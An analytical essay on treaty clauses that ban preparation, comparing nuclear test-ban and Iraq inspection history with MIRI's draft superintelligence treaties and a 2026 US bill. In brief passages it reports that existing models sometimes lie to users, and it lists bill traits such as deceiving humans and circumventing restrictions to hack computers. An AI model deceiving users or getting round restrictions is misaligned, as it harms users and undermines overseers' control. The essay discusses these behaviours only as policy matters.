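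The study's main limit on the question of preparation is that Vaynman and Volpe count only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They leave out components, production methods and technologies that merely improve a weapon, which make up much of what a ban on preparation would cover. They expected most of these to be widely used and their military uses to be hard to distinguish from civilian ones. But they also thought states had little to gain from limiting them, so a lack of treaties would be little evidence that these traits prevent agreement.

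The classification also involves a good deal of judgement, because the authors had to weigh conflicting signs to give each feature one of only two grades. They treat the Biological Weapons Convention, the one treaty in the worst group, as support for their theory because states cannot properly verify compliance with it, but a sceptic could count it as a counterexample.

Vaynman and Volpe expect both features to be unfavourable for AI, and they suggest that in such cases states should regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. They concede that states could then respond only after the damage was done, which is a serious drawback for a treaty meant to prevent it.

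### What inspectors could learn

A state that is not cheating may still refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain why with a model in which one state could secretly arm and another could respond with an attack or an arms race. Both would do better with a deal, because arming and fighting are expensive. But inspections must have a good enough chance of detecting cheating to deter it, without revealing so much about the host that the inspecting state would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal.

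An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions can clash. Suppose the host loses 2 units by working in secret for a year and has a 10 per cent chance of producing a weapon, which would leave it 100 units better off than if the deal simply collapsed. A year of cheating then gains the host 8 units on average. Suppose also that the deal is worth 20 units to the host, and that the host loses this value if the other side finds out.

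The other side finds out if the work succeeds, because the new weapon becomes known, or if the work fails but inspectors notice it. If inspectors notice a third of failed attempts, the chance of discovery is 10 per cent plus a third of 90 per cent, or 40 per cent. The expected loss is then 8 units, which equals the gain, so any weaker inspection makes cheating worthwhile. Suppose that inspectors thorough enough to notice more than a quarter of failed attempts would also learn how to defeat the host's army. The host will not admit them, so the two states cannot reach a deal that both would have preferred.

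A ban on preparation makes such a clash more likely. Early dual-use work is hard to notice, so inspectors need more access to have the same chance of finding it.

A state may be protecting an embarrassing secret. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspection of its armed forces partly because inspectors would have seen how little it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France and feared that France would stop believing the promise.

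Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the talks on the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed inspecting a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing details of permitted missiles. This method needs a physical object to scan, so it would be of little use against a group of physicists doing calculations.

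### Two errors about Iraq

Before the Gulf War of 1991, both IAEA inspectors and American intelligence agencies missed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme, although Iraq had come very close to producing a weapon. For years after the war, Iraq kept hiding parts of the programme and most of its biological weapons work. Outsiders learned of this hidden work only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

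American analysts reasonably concluded that a lack of evidence against Iraq meant little, but this left Iraq with almost no way to look innocent. In 1997, 1999 and 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that it was still pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman, citing the commission that later investigated the intelligence, say the agencies based this judgement almost entirely on presumption.

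The most specific evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme was its attempt to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that the tubes were for uranium centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more probably for ordinary artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, nevertheless presented the tubes to the UN Security Council in February 2003 as evidence against Iraq. In March, two weeks before the invasion began, Mohamed ElBaradei told the Council that the IAEA had found no sign that the tubes were for anything but rockets.

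After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group also concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. It found no active weapons programme, contrary to Washington's claims. But Washington had been partly right about Saddam's intentions, because the group found that Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended.

Iraq had strengthened the suspicion by obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam's palaces and at the security organisation that had concealed his weapons programmes and also protected his life. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing whether a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he was protecting himself rather than a weapon, and that most American officials misread him.

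They also argue that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and the war would not have happened. That is less certain, because their evidence that full inspection was possible comes from the Iraq Survey Group, which worked in an occupied country and could question captured officials. A government still in power would have kept more control over its scientists and files.

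### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 100 countries have civil programmes that could hide weapons work, and that two of the programmes are illicit. A test based on suspicious purchases, secrecy and so on catches 90 per cent of illicit programmes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of lawful ones. The average results would be these:

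| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit programmes | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Lawful programmes | 9.8 | 88.2 | 98 |
| Total | 11.6 | 88.4 | 100 |

Only 1.8 of the 11.6 flagged programmes (about 16 per cent) are illicit, so a government that treated every flag as proof would be wrong about five times out of six.

Making the test more sensitive barely helps. Even if it caught every illicit programme, the share of flagged programmes that are illicit would rise only to 17 per cent. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of lawful programmes instead of 10, the share would be about 65 per cent. If the original test were instead paired with an equally accurate, independent one, about 62 per cent of the programmes flagged by both would be illicit.

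Iraq had cheated before, so analysts had good reason to suspect it more than most states. If 20 of the 100 programmes were illicit, to reflect that higher suspicion, a single flag would be right 69 per cent of the time. But the analysts' evidence was not independent. An analyst who already presumed a hidden programme could read both the tubes and the obstruction as signs of it, which made the two together look stronger than they were.

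A flag is therefore a better reason to ask questions than to impose a penalty. The Chemical Weapons Convention follows this approach. A party that suspects another can request a challenge inspection without first proving its case, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it.

### The dropped ban on preparing a nuclear test

Negotiators who foresee such disputes may decide to leave preparation out of a treaty. In Geneva between 1994 and 1996, negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) considered banning preparation but left it out.

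A Swedish draft of December 1993 prohibited "preparing" a nuclear explosion as well as carrying one out. Germany and Sweden pressed for this so that other states could act before a test instead of detecting it afterwards. *Unfinished Business*, UNIDIR's history of the negotiations, records that France, Russia, Britain, the United States and, to many people's surprise, Australia lobbied hard against the proposal. They said that preparations would be difficult to define and to distinguish from legitimate work, and that verification would become much more expensive and complicated. Lars Norberg, the Swedish ambassador, accepted that preparations would be difficult to define and verify, but thought it logical to include "at least direct preparations leading up to a nuclear test".

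*Implementing the Comprehensive Test Ban* (Arnett 1994) listed what preparation for a nuclear test might involve, from setting up an organisation and drawing up plans to building a device, digging a shaft and installing the device in it. A state that already has nuclear weapons does some of this anyway. Norberg's "direct preparations" would presumably have covered only the last few steps.

Arnett also opposed special inspections to look for test preparations. He expected India, Pakistan and Israel, which kept their nuclear capabilities deliberately ambiguous, to reject any treaty that included such inspections. He thought that a government determined to test would not stop because others had noticed. On 16 September 1993, for example, American officials said that China was about to test, and China tested on 5 October.

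India's record supports his argument less well. Arnett cites an Indian press report that the government gave up a planned test in 1984 after an American satellite detected the preparations. In December 1995, after his book appeared, American officials confronted India with similar evidence, and India again did not test. In May 1998 it hid its preparations better, and its tests surprised American intelligence. Early warning can therefore prevent a test, as Germany and Sweden believed, although in these cases it did so without a treaty ban on preparation.

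Iran proposed closing the nuclear test sites instead, and several non-aligned states supported the idea. The United States refused, saying the sites were also research laboratories. To help the conference agree on the treaty's scope, Germany and Sweden eventually withdrew their own proposal, according to Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). Germany then suggested letting the treaty's Executive Council consider concerns about "apparently imminent non-compliance", but the negotiators dropped that too.

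Article I of the final text forbids parties from carrying out a nuclear explosion and requires them to prevent any such explosion under their jurisdiction or control. It also forbids "in any way participating in the carrying out" of one. According to the commentary on an Australian draft with similar wording, this language practically banned preparation too. UNIDIR sees some value in the failed proposal because it put concern about preparations on the negotiating record, where states could later invoke it.

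That record could equally help the accused state, since the negotiators considered a ban on preparation and left it out. The state could also argue that no one has participated in carrying out an explosion that never took place. Under the International Court of Justice's reasoning about the Danube dam, a state that digs a test shaft has probably not breached the treaty while it can still abandon the test.

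### What the test ban leaves open

At first the United States, Russia, Britain and France avoided defining a nuclear explosion so that they could keep conducting very small tests. In private they disagreed about how small the tests should be. UNIDIR reports that the United States wanted a limit equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, Britain about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tonnes and France between 100 and 300 tonnes. They eventually accepted a limit of zero, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still does not define a nuclear explosion.

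Indonesia tried to extend the ban to computer simulation. It proposed removing the word "explosion" so that the treaty would cover every nuclear weapon test, but withdrew the proposal in February 1996. In the book Arnett edited, the researcher Annette Schaper had judged that simulation could not be effectively banned. Subcritical experiments also remain lawful on the usual reading of the treaty. American plans for a series of these experiments frustrated Egypt, Iran and several other states, which briefly took up Indonesia's wording.

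Many non-aligned states then tried to have the preamble say that the treaty should end the development and improvement of nuclear weapons. Acronym reports that France, Britain and the United States refused to make this an objective, but allowed the preamble to mention constraints on development as a consequence of ending explosions. If the treaty's purpose had been to stop weapons development, a critic could have argued that simulation and subcritical experiments defeated that purpose.

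The treaty has never entered into force, although Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported that a 179th state had recently ratified it. To enter into force, it needs ratification by every state on a fixed list. In 2025 nine of those ratifications were missing, including Russia's, which it had revoked in 2023, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. Until the treaty is in force, no state can demand an on-site inspection under it.

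That leaves no agreed way to settle the latest accusations. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported that President Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny, and that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. Rombach and Wirth, in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, treat the charge against China as unconfirmed.

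A state can muffle a small underground explosion, making it harder for distant seismometers to detect. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). The blast, in a tunnel, imitated a muffled nuclear explosion of the kind that China is alleged to have conducted (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). In foreign satellite images, work on such a tunnel could look much like preparation for a nuclear test, and under the ban that Germany and Sweden wanted, the United States might have had to prove that it was not.

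## The clause in draft AI treaties and bills

The negotiators of the nuclear test ban left preparation out of the treaty because they could not agree on how to define it or check for it. People who want to ban artificial superintelligence have included preparation in their proposals. The most detailed of these are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's two draft treaties and a bill that two American lawmakers introduced in September 2026.

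A draft treaty from 2023 had already proposed an international cap on the computation used to train AI. Both MIRI texts include such a cap and add controls on chips and research.

### What the book version defines

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version published with the 2025 book, defines ASI as any AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", a capability no inspector could safely test for.

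*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a critique of similar proposals, calls definitions by outcome legally insufficient because regulation has to act before the harm. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that performs at human level across all cognitive tasks.) It recommends clear thresholds instead, and argues that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors. The history is more mixed, since the Korean declaration banned enrichment plants and failed, while the NPT does not ban them and has held up better.

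Article II of the book version of MIRI's draft treaty defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that "substantially increase the risk" of someone creating ASI, including "precursor steps as laid out in this treaty". Articles IV to IX, which cover training, chips and research, set out those steps.

The draft does not connect this definition to Article I's ban on activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Treaty". The two standards also differ a little, since a company that hides chips from inspectors increases the risk of ASI without bringing the technology any closer. But an interpreter would probably read the provisions together, because both refer to steps that the treaty describes elsewhere. On that reading, nobody has to measure how far a project has moved toward ASI. A training run above the limit counts as a material advance because the drafters decided in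 advance that runs of that size matter. An accuser would have a weak case against conduct that no article covers.

### What changed in November 2025

Scher and colleagues kept the main clause and the basic numbers but changed much of what surrounds them.

| | Book version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs | A 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council | A council that starts with the United States and China and can expand |
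| Training that needs supervision | The developer's government reports it first, and 30 days' silence from the agency counts as approval | Coalition authorities must approve and monitor it |
| Research restrictions | Five categories | Research that advances toward ASI or would undermine the agreement |
| Response to violations | Sanctions and similar measures first, force as a last resort | Sanctions and visa bans, then "Disrupt ASI development if needed" |

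Scher and colleagues also want to halt progress at an earlier point, before anyone creates AGI that could automate AI research, because they think such a system could lead to ASI within months or a few years. The Vienna Convention requires readers to consider a treaty's purpose when they interpret its terms. If the purpose is to stop short of automated AI research, a step can count as a material advance even while ASI itself is still far off.

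They acknowledge that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian government. They think it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but could become less effective as AI advances.

### The limits on training and chips

The book version bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It sets a lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> for post-training, which covers further training of a model after the initial phase and any training of an AI that existed before the treaty. Parties must report runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP before they start, hand over the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. The treaty's new agency, the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), can pause a run if it sees worrying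 capabilities. Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers need no permission.

The agency's council could, by a two-thirds vote, allow runs above the numerical limit for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety evaluations. These exceptions would depend on purpose, much like the Chemical Weapons Convention's exemptions for medicine and industry.

Scher and colleagues set the training limit low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and setting it too high could be disastrous. Of two models they mention, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow, and gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. But if the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate they cite, a developer could reproduce DeepSeek-R1's capabilities within the limit using methods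 about fifteen months newer.

The agency has to know where the chips are to enforce the training limits. The drafts measure the chips' capacity in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip. They require any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. The book version rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations per second, so readers can calculate how long a cluster at the limit would take to reach each threshold.

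| Computation | What begins at this level | Time at full speed | Time at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Reporting | 7 days | 15 days |
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Ban on post-training | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | 4 years |

The half-speed column is more realistic, and Scher and colleagues assume that speed when they estimate training costs. The chip limit supports the main ban well, because few developers would wait four years for a model that size. It supports the post-training ban less well, because someone with a copy of a strong existing model and a cluster just under the limit could break that ban in about five months on unmonitored chips. Under the book version, parties would make "reasonable efforts" to track sales of smaller batches of chips, but this might not catch the buyer.

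Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference, which means running a model that already exists. The book version suggests cameras, power measurements, devices on the chips and rerunning a sample of the declared work. If these measures did not give enough assurance that the computing was permitted, the owner would have to switch the chips off, even if nobody had shown a violation.

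The book version also makes withdrawal harder than the NPT does. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its monitored clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment.

### The five kinds of restricted research

Article VIII of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lists what it calls restricted research:

- improvements to the methods used to create the most advanced models, if they would make AI more capable or more efficient
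- methods for spreading training over many sites, or for training on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The second category mainly keeps monitoring effective, since developers who could train a model on scattered home computers would not need a monitored cluster. The third addresses unknown routes to ASI. The drafters could not describe an approach that nobody has invented, so they restricted the whole field.

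None of the five categories requires the research to matter much. An algorithm that made training 1 per cent cheaper would fall into the first, and a scientist could tell that the rules applied just from knowing what the project was about. The agency then classifies all restricted research as either controlled or banned. Governments must monitor controlled research and open it to the agency's review. They must prevent banned research, and may not fund, host, teach or publish it. The article does not say how the agency should choose between the two classes. Presumably it would ban the work it thought most important, so officials would still end up judging materiality project by project.

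Scher and colleagues describe their own restrictions as "narrowly targeted" at research that advances toward ASI or would undermine the agreement, though they say the restrictions may eventually expand. A rule in those terms would permit more harmless work, but it would be harder to apply because somebody would have to predict what each project would lead to. The IAEA's Additional Protocol avoids such predictions by defining the research it covers by subject. However, it only requires states to declare that research, so it has less reason to be narrow than a treaty that bans research.

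### Checking on researchers

Algorithms leave no plant or stockpile to inspect, so the book version would monitor people. The agency's staff could interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects or now worked on related ones, track where those researchers lived and worked, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. Each government would need its own agency to explain the rules to scientists and penalise violations, and a secure way for scientists to report restricted discoveries they made by accident.

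The drafters cite an estimate by David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. Tracking so few people would be feasible, but Luan was talking about who could lead such a project. Far more people could discover a useful algorithmic improvement. Interviews would also reveal less if AI systems did much of the research.

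Whistleblowers might be more useful. Parties would have to protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith, along with their families, and offer them asylum. Contracts that forbade employees to make such reports would be void.

The agency could carry out up to twenty challenge inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. A majority of its council would first have to approve each one. Inspections are easier to start under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because its council can only vote to stop them. But the agency's inspectors would have a longer list of things to look for, including hidden chips, undeclared data centres and forbidden research.

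### Force on credible evidence

Article XII of the book version allows a party to take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that someone is conducting activities aimed at ASI in violation of the treaty, or imminently intends to. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chip clusters and destroying AI hardware by military means. They must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

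Article XII requires evidence that the activities are "aimed at" ASI, and Article II presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits has that aim. A company that carelessly ran a medical model slightly over 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would therefore satisfy the condition, although bombing its data centre would be disproportionate. The presumption covers only the training limits, so a state that wanted to use force against hidden chips or a research group would still need evidence of what they were for.

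If every council member votes, an inspection needs eight of fifteen votes, but a single party can decide by itself to use force, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. Since evidence of preparation can be as misleading as the aluminium tubes in Iraq, it seems that using force should require more agreement than an inspection. The drafters argue that ASI could arrive too quickly for slower procedures, and that self-defence under the UN Charter may therefore have to be pre-emptive.

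That is a bold reading of the Charter, and it conflicts with O'Connell's account of the law on force. Parties to the treaty would at least have agreed in advance not to treat measured Protective Actions as aggression. But Article XII also applies to states outside the treaty, including those that have withdrawn, and they would not have agreed to this. The November version also keeps some form of disruption as an option if sanctions are not enough.

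### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced their bill on 23 September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill treats an AI as ASI if it outperforms people at most kinds of cognitive work. An AI also qualifies if it could cause humanity's destruction or disempowerment, a criterion close to MIRI's definition.

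*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by sponsors Sanders and Casar, defined ASI more broadly, as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Much existing AI arguably fits that definition.

Besides ASI itself, the bill bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen reports in the magazine Reason (November 2026) that the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Casar also mentioned a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify its own functions, according to Roll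 Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the listed traits, and counts a company's internal use as deployment.

"Could lead to" is a much weaker condition than "materially advance" because it requires only a possibility, and almost any improvement in AI could lead to superintelligence. What the clause forbids therefore depends mostly on its list of six traits. If a court treated the list as complete, the general words would add little. If it treated the traits as examples, a developer could hardly know what else was forbidden, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that fails to give fair notice.

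The bill also differs from MIRI's drafts in regulating what a system can do rather than how developers build it. A developer knows before a training run how much computation it will use, but may learn only afterwards that the model can deceive people. A company that tested less for such traits would therefore know less about whether it was breaking the law.

A separate part of the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, ten times MIRI's limit, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell such systems. They would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release.

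Four invented models, all trained after the rules took effect and none of them superintelligent, show how differently the two approaches work:

| New model | Book version of the treaty | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, greatly accelerates AI research | Allowed if reported first, but the agency can pause the training | Banned |
| 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, no listed trait | Banned | Allowed |
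| 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, greatly accelerates AI research | Banned | Banned |
| 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, no listed trait | Banned | Paused, then allowed with federal approval |

The bill covers the small but dangerous model in the first row, which a limit on computation would not. MIRI's limits are easier to verify from outside, because inspectors can count chips without testing every model.

### Penalties and fault

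Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). In their summary, the sponsors compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which presumably means that the government would shut them down. The bill would also punish attempts to violate or circumvent the bans, so someone could go to prison for trying and failing to build a system that is banned only because it could lead to something worse.

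Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustified risk. A developer who was surprised by a model's abilities would probably not be guilty, but one whose previous model had nearly shown a listed trait would have a harder time claiming to be surprised.

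This is a lower standard than in the American sanctions laws of the 1990s, which required a supplier to know what it was contributing to. The lawyer's critique of outcome-based bans goes further and proposes strict liability, under which fault does not matter, noting that product safety law and export controls already work this way. Strict liability may be reasonable for fines, but it is harder to defend for a prison sentence when the forbidden trait may emerge in training without anyone planning it.

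### Whether the bill covers current systems

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have already built. He cites the sponsors' September press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions. Both abilities are among the traits listed in the bill, and because the bill bans possession, a company could break the law by keeping a model it had already trained.

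Other evidence supports his view. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen accepts that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. On deception, Scher and colleagues had noted a year earlier that existing models sometimes lied to users despite their developers' best efforts.

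The sponsors have only partly answered this. When they introduced the bill, Casar said it would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The pause does cover only very large models, but the ban on precursor traits could also apply to smaller ones. Sanders and Casar may not see the coverage of current systems as a mistake, since they cited those systems' abilities as a reason to act. In that case, supporters would have to defend the bill as a ban on some present technology as well as on steps toward a future one.

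Others who share the sponsors' concern would prefer a narrower bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. In November Casar himself suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Asked how that would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term once and does not define it. A narrower bill would still need a limit on how much of the research an AI may do, and the first precursor trait does not set one.

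### National bans and the missing treaty

A British bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). National laws have a practical advantage over a treaty because police and courts already exist to enforce them, but they do little to stop developers in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

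Casar said this is why some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department toward agreements to ban superintelligence. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress, which Republicans control. The week it was introduced, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever won the race to superintelligence would win.

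## Testing the AI clause on hard cases

If governments adopted a treaty like MIRI's, officials would soon have to apply it to work that falls near its edges. Five invented cases show how much would depend on their choice of test:

- a training method that needs a tenth of the usual computation, so that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP does the work of 10<sup>25</sup>
- interpretability research, which studies how a model works inside, that also turns out to improve training
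- agent software, which lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, and leaves the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) as they were
- an existing model that a company sets to work on AI research
- a more efficient chip for phones

In the table below, the purpose test bans work that aims at ASI. The stage test allows research but bans building frontier (the most advanced) systems. The inherent-danger test bans any kind of work that solves a major problem in building ASI. The number is the draft's limit on training computation, and the list is the book version's five categories of restricted research.

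| Case | Purpose | Stage | Inherent danger | Number | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training method | Allowed unless the aim is ASI | Allowed until someone trains a frontier model with it | Banned | Allowed | Restricted |
| Interpretability that improves training | Allowed | Allowed until a developer uses the improvement | Study allowed, improvement banned | Allowed | Study allowed, improvement restricted |
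| Agent software | Allowed unless the aim is ASI | Allowed until someone joins it to a frontier model | Arguable | Allowed | Allowed |
| Existing model doing AI research | Allowed unless the aim is ASI | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Depends on the subject of the research |
| Phone chip | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Possibly restricted |

The limit on training computation stops none of the five cases. The list may cover the phone chip, which is probably the least dangerous of them, but it does not cover the agent software.

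### A tenfold cheaper training method

A developer with the new method can stay under 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and still train a model that used to need ten times as much computation. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement, so the method would deliver about two years of ordinary progress at once. They also cite an estimate that an earlier advance of similar size, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

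Both versions of the draft restrict research into such a method, but their thresholds differ. In the book version, from *If Anyone Builds It*, the research article (Article VIII) covers any improvement to training methods that raises capability or efficiency. The November version covers methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computation required or "significantly increase" capabilities. A tenfold cut in computation would meet either standard. Forty-five successive savings of 5 per cent would also produce a tenfold cut, but none of them alone would "dramatically reduce" the computation required.

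The November version has a second defence, which is a whitelist of techniques for training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must also approve each of these runs in writing. A developer could not lawfully use the new method at that scale until the technical body listed it, even if it had been discovered innocently. Nobody checks runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and a run just under that threshold using the new method would achieve almost as much as a 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP run without it.

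Officials could respond by dividing every limit by ten, but the rules could then cover hobbyists. Scher and colleagues set the monitoring threshold at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP partly because hobbyists would not reach it by accident. A single H100 running at full speed would reach the lower threshold of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in twelve days.

### Interpretability research that improves training

A purpose test permits the study itself, because the researchers want to understand models and make them safer. The test is harder to apply to the improvement they find along the way, which would work just as well for a developer with other aims.

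Neither version of the research article exempts safety research. The November text exempts work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, but that does not cover studying the inside of a general-purpose model. Under the book version, the laboratory could continue its study, but the improvement would become restricted research, however small it was. If the agency classed the improvement as banned, the laboratory could not publish it. The laboratory could ask the agency for a ruling beforehand, though a cautious laboratory might choose another subject instead.

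Blocking interpretability research would harm the treaty's prospects. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only when the field of alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has years of solved problems behind it, and interpretability is one of the main ways of working on those problems. The November version's higher bar seems better here because it would let a laboratory publish a study with a small useful side effect, although such side effects accumulate.

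### Agent software that leaves the weights alone

The book version does not restrict agent software. *Article II* excludes from "methods used to create frontier models" any method that does not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. The treaty's article on research relies on that definition, and none of its other four categories covers agent software. The training limits do not apply either, because the draft counts only computation that adjusts parameters.

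The November version keeps the definition but drops the defined term from its research article. The article now lists improvements to methods "for training general-purpose AI systems", which does not describe agent software. But the word "includes" introduces that list, so it is not complete, and the sentence before it restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI". The drafters' commentary also lists better inference algorithms among the advances the ban needs to cover. The November version therefore probably restricts a powerful new agent program but not a minor one.

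This wording makes the main clause circular. *Article I* forbids activities that materially advance toward ASI "as described" in the treaty. The book version lists five categories of research, none of which contains the word "materially". In the November version, the research article repeats the phrase, so somebody has to decide whether it means causal contribution, earlier arrival or remaining distance.

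The book version's omission could be serious. Both versions define AI as a "computational system", which would include a model together with the software around it. If agent software turned a lawful model into ASI, the developer would have broken the ban on ASI without first breaking any rule on preparation, which the clause was meant to prevent.

### An existing model set to do AI research

Both versions let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues explained that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough that running them would "substantially advance the creation of superintelligence". Evidence for testing that view now is available from only two companies, and it conflicts.

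In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research and development its model Claude was leading. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three figures that would let the public follow AI development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 groups. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the automation on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. By August Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised, and it did none of the work entirely by itself.

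One Claude model was grading another, so the result calls for some caution. Claude's share of the work also doesn't show how much faster research would go. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also collaborated on most of the remaining tasks.

The evaluator METR looked at speed directly, and its estimate that the pace had doubled bears on the American bill. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but outsiders cannot retrace its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had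 found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Such help could be important without measurably speeding up progress, so the two statements may be compatible, but they leave the size of the effect at Google unclear.

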